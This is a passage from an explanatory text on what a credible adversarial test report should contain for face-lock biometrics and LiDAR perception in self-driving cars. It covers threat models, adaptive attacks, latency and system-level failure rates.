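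ISO/IEC 30107 covers attacks presented to a biometric sensor, such as a mask or photograph. It does not cover points an attacker edits after the sensor records them. Under Part 3, testers report the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine, separately for each type of attack. Suppose a face lock accepts 10 of 500 paper photographs and 40 of 50 photographs with false projected depth. The combined rate of about 9% would hide the 80% rate for the second type. The standard does not set an acceptable rate, so others must decide on one.

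### What a credible test report would contain

Since none of these rules requires a full adversarial test, whoever approves or buys a system has to decide what evidence to ask for. A credible report would begin with the threat model: what the attacker knows, what equipment they have and how close they can get. For a car, that includes the number of false points, the width of the sector from which the attacker can remove real points, and the exact sensor model, because newer sensors resist injection better. For a face lock, it includes the number of attempts and whether the attacker can see confidence scores.

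Testers should attack the complete system, including any filter, fusion rule and tracker. DUP-Net failed under an adaptive attack, so a report that contains only static tests should be rejected. Testers should also try attacks that do not need gradients, and count an input as safe only if every attack on it fails. If the defence comes with a certificate, the report should state which changes the proof covers and how large they can be.

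At least part of the test should use real data from the product's own sensor, recorded at realistic distances and in different weather. The test report should separate results for physical attacks from results for points that testers inserted by computer. It should also give accuracy on clean data from the same sensor, because nearly all use involves no attack. A defence that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine face scans turns away 10,000 in every million, even if only one scan in that million is an attack. In a self-driving car, the equivalent errors are needless braking and missed obstacles in ordinary traffic.

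The report should include delay because a correct answer can come too late. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres per second. It would travel 44 metres in the 3.2 seconds that IF-Defense needs for one object, 7 metres in PointCert's half second, and 3 centimetres in APC's 0.002 seconds. Those times come from small point clouds on research computers, so testers have to measure the delay on the vehicle's own hardware, both in normal use and under attack. In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in full-system simulations that attacks that only slow perception can change how a vehicle responds to other traffic and to signals.

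Finally, the report should give the outcome for the whole system: collisions, hard braking and traffic violations for a vehicle, or false acceptances for a lock. Testers need to run the same scenarios with and without the attack, and with and without the defence, enough times to estimate the failure rate reliably. Wang and colleagues ran each stop-sign attack ten times at each speed. Zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, while zero in 300 runs would lower that limit to 1%. The relevant figure for a lock is the attacker's chance of success over all permitted attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance, five attempts give the attacker a 41% chance of getting in.

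The same results can justify one deployment and not another. A shuttle that runs at 10 km/h on a private site can stop within a short distance, and its operator can control who places objects on the route. A taxi at 50 km/h on public roads has neither advantage, so approving it would require separate tests at that speed and against attackers with open access to the road.
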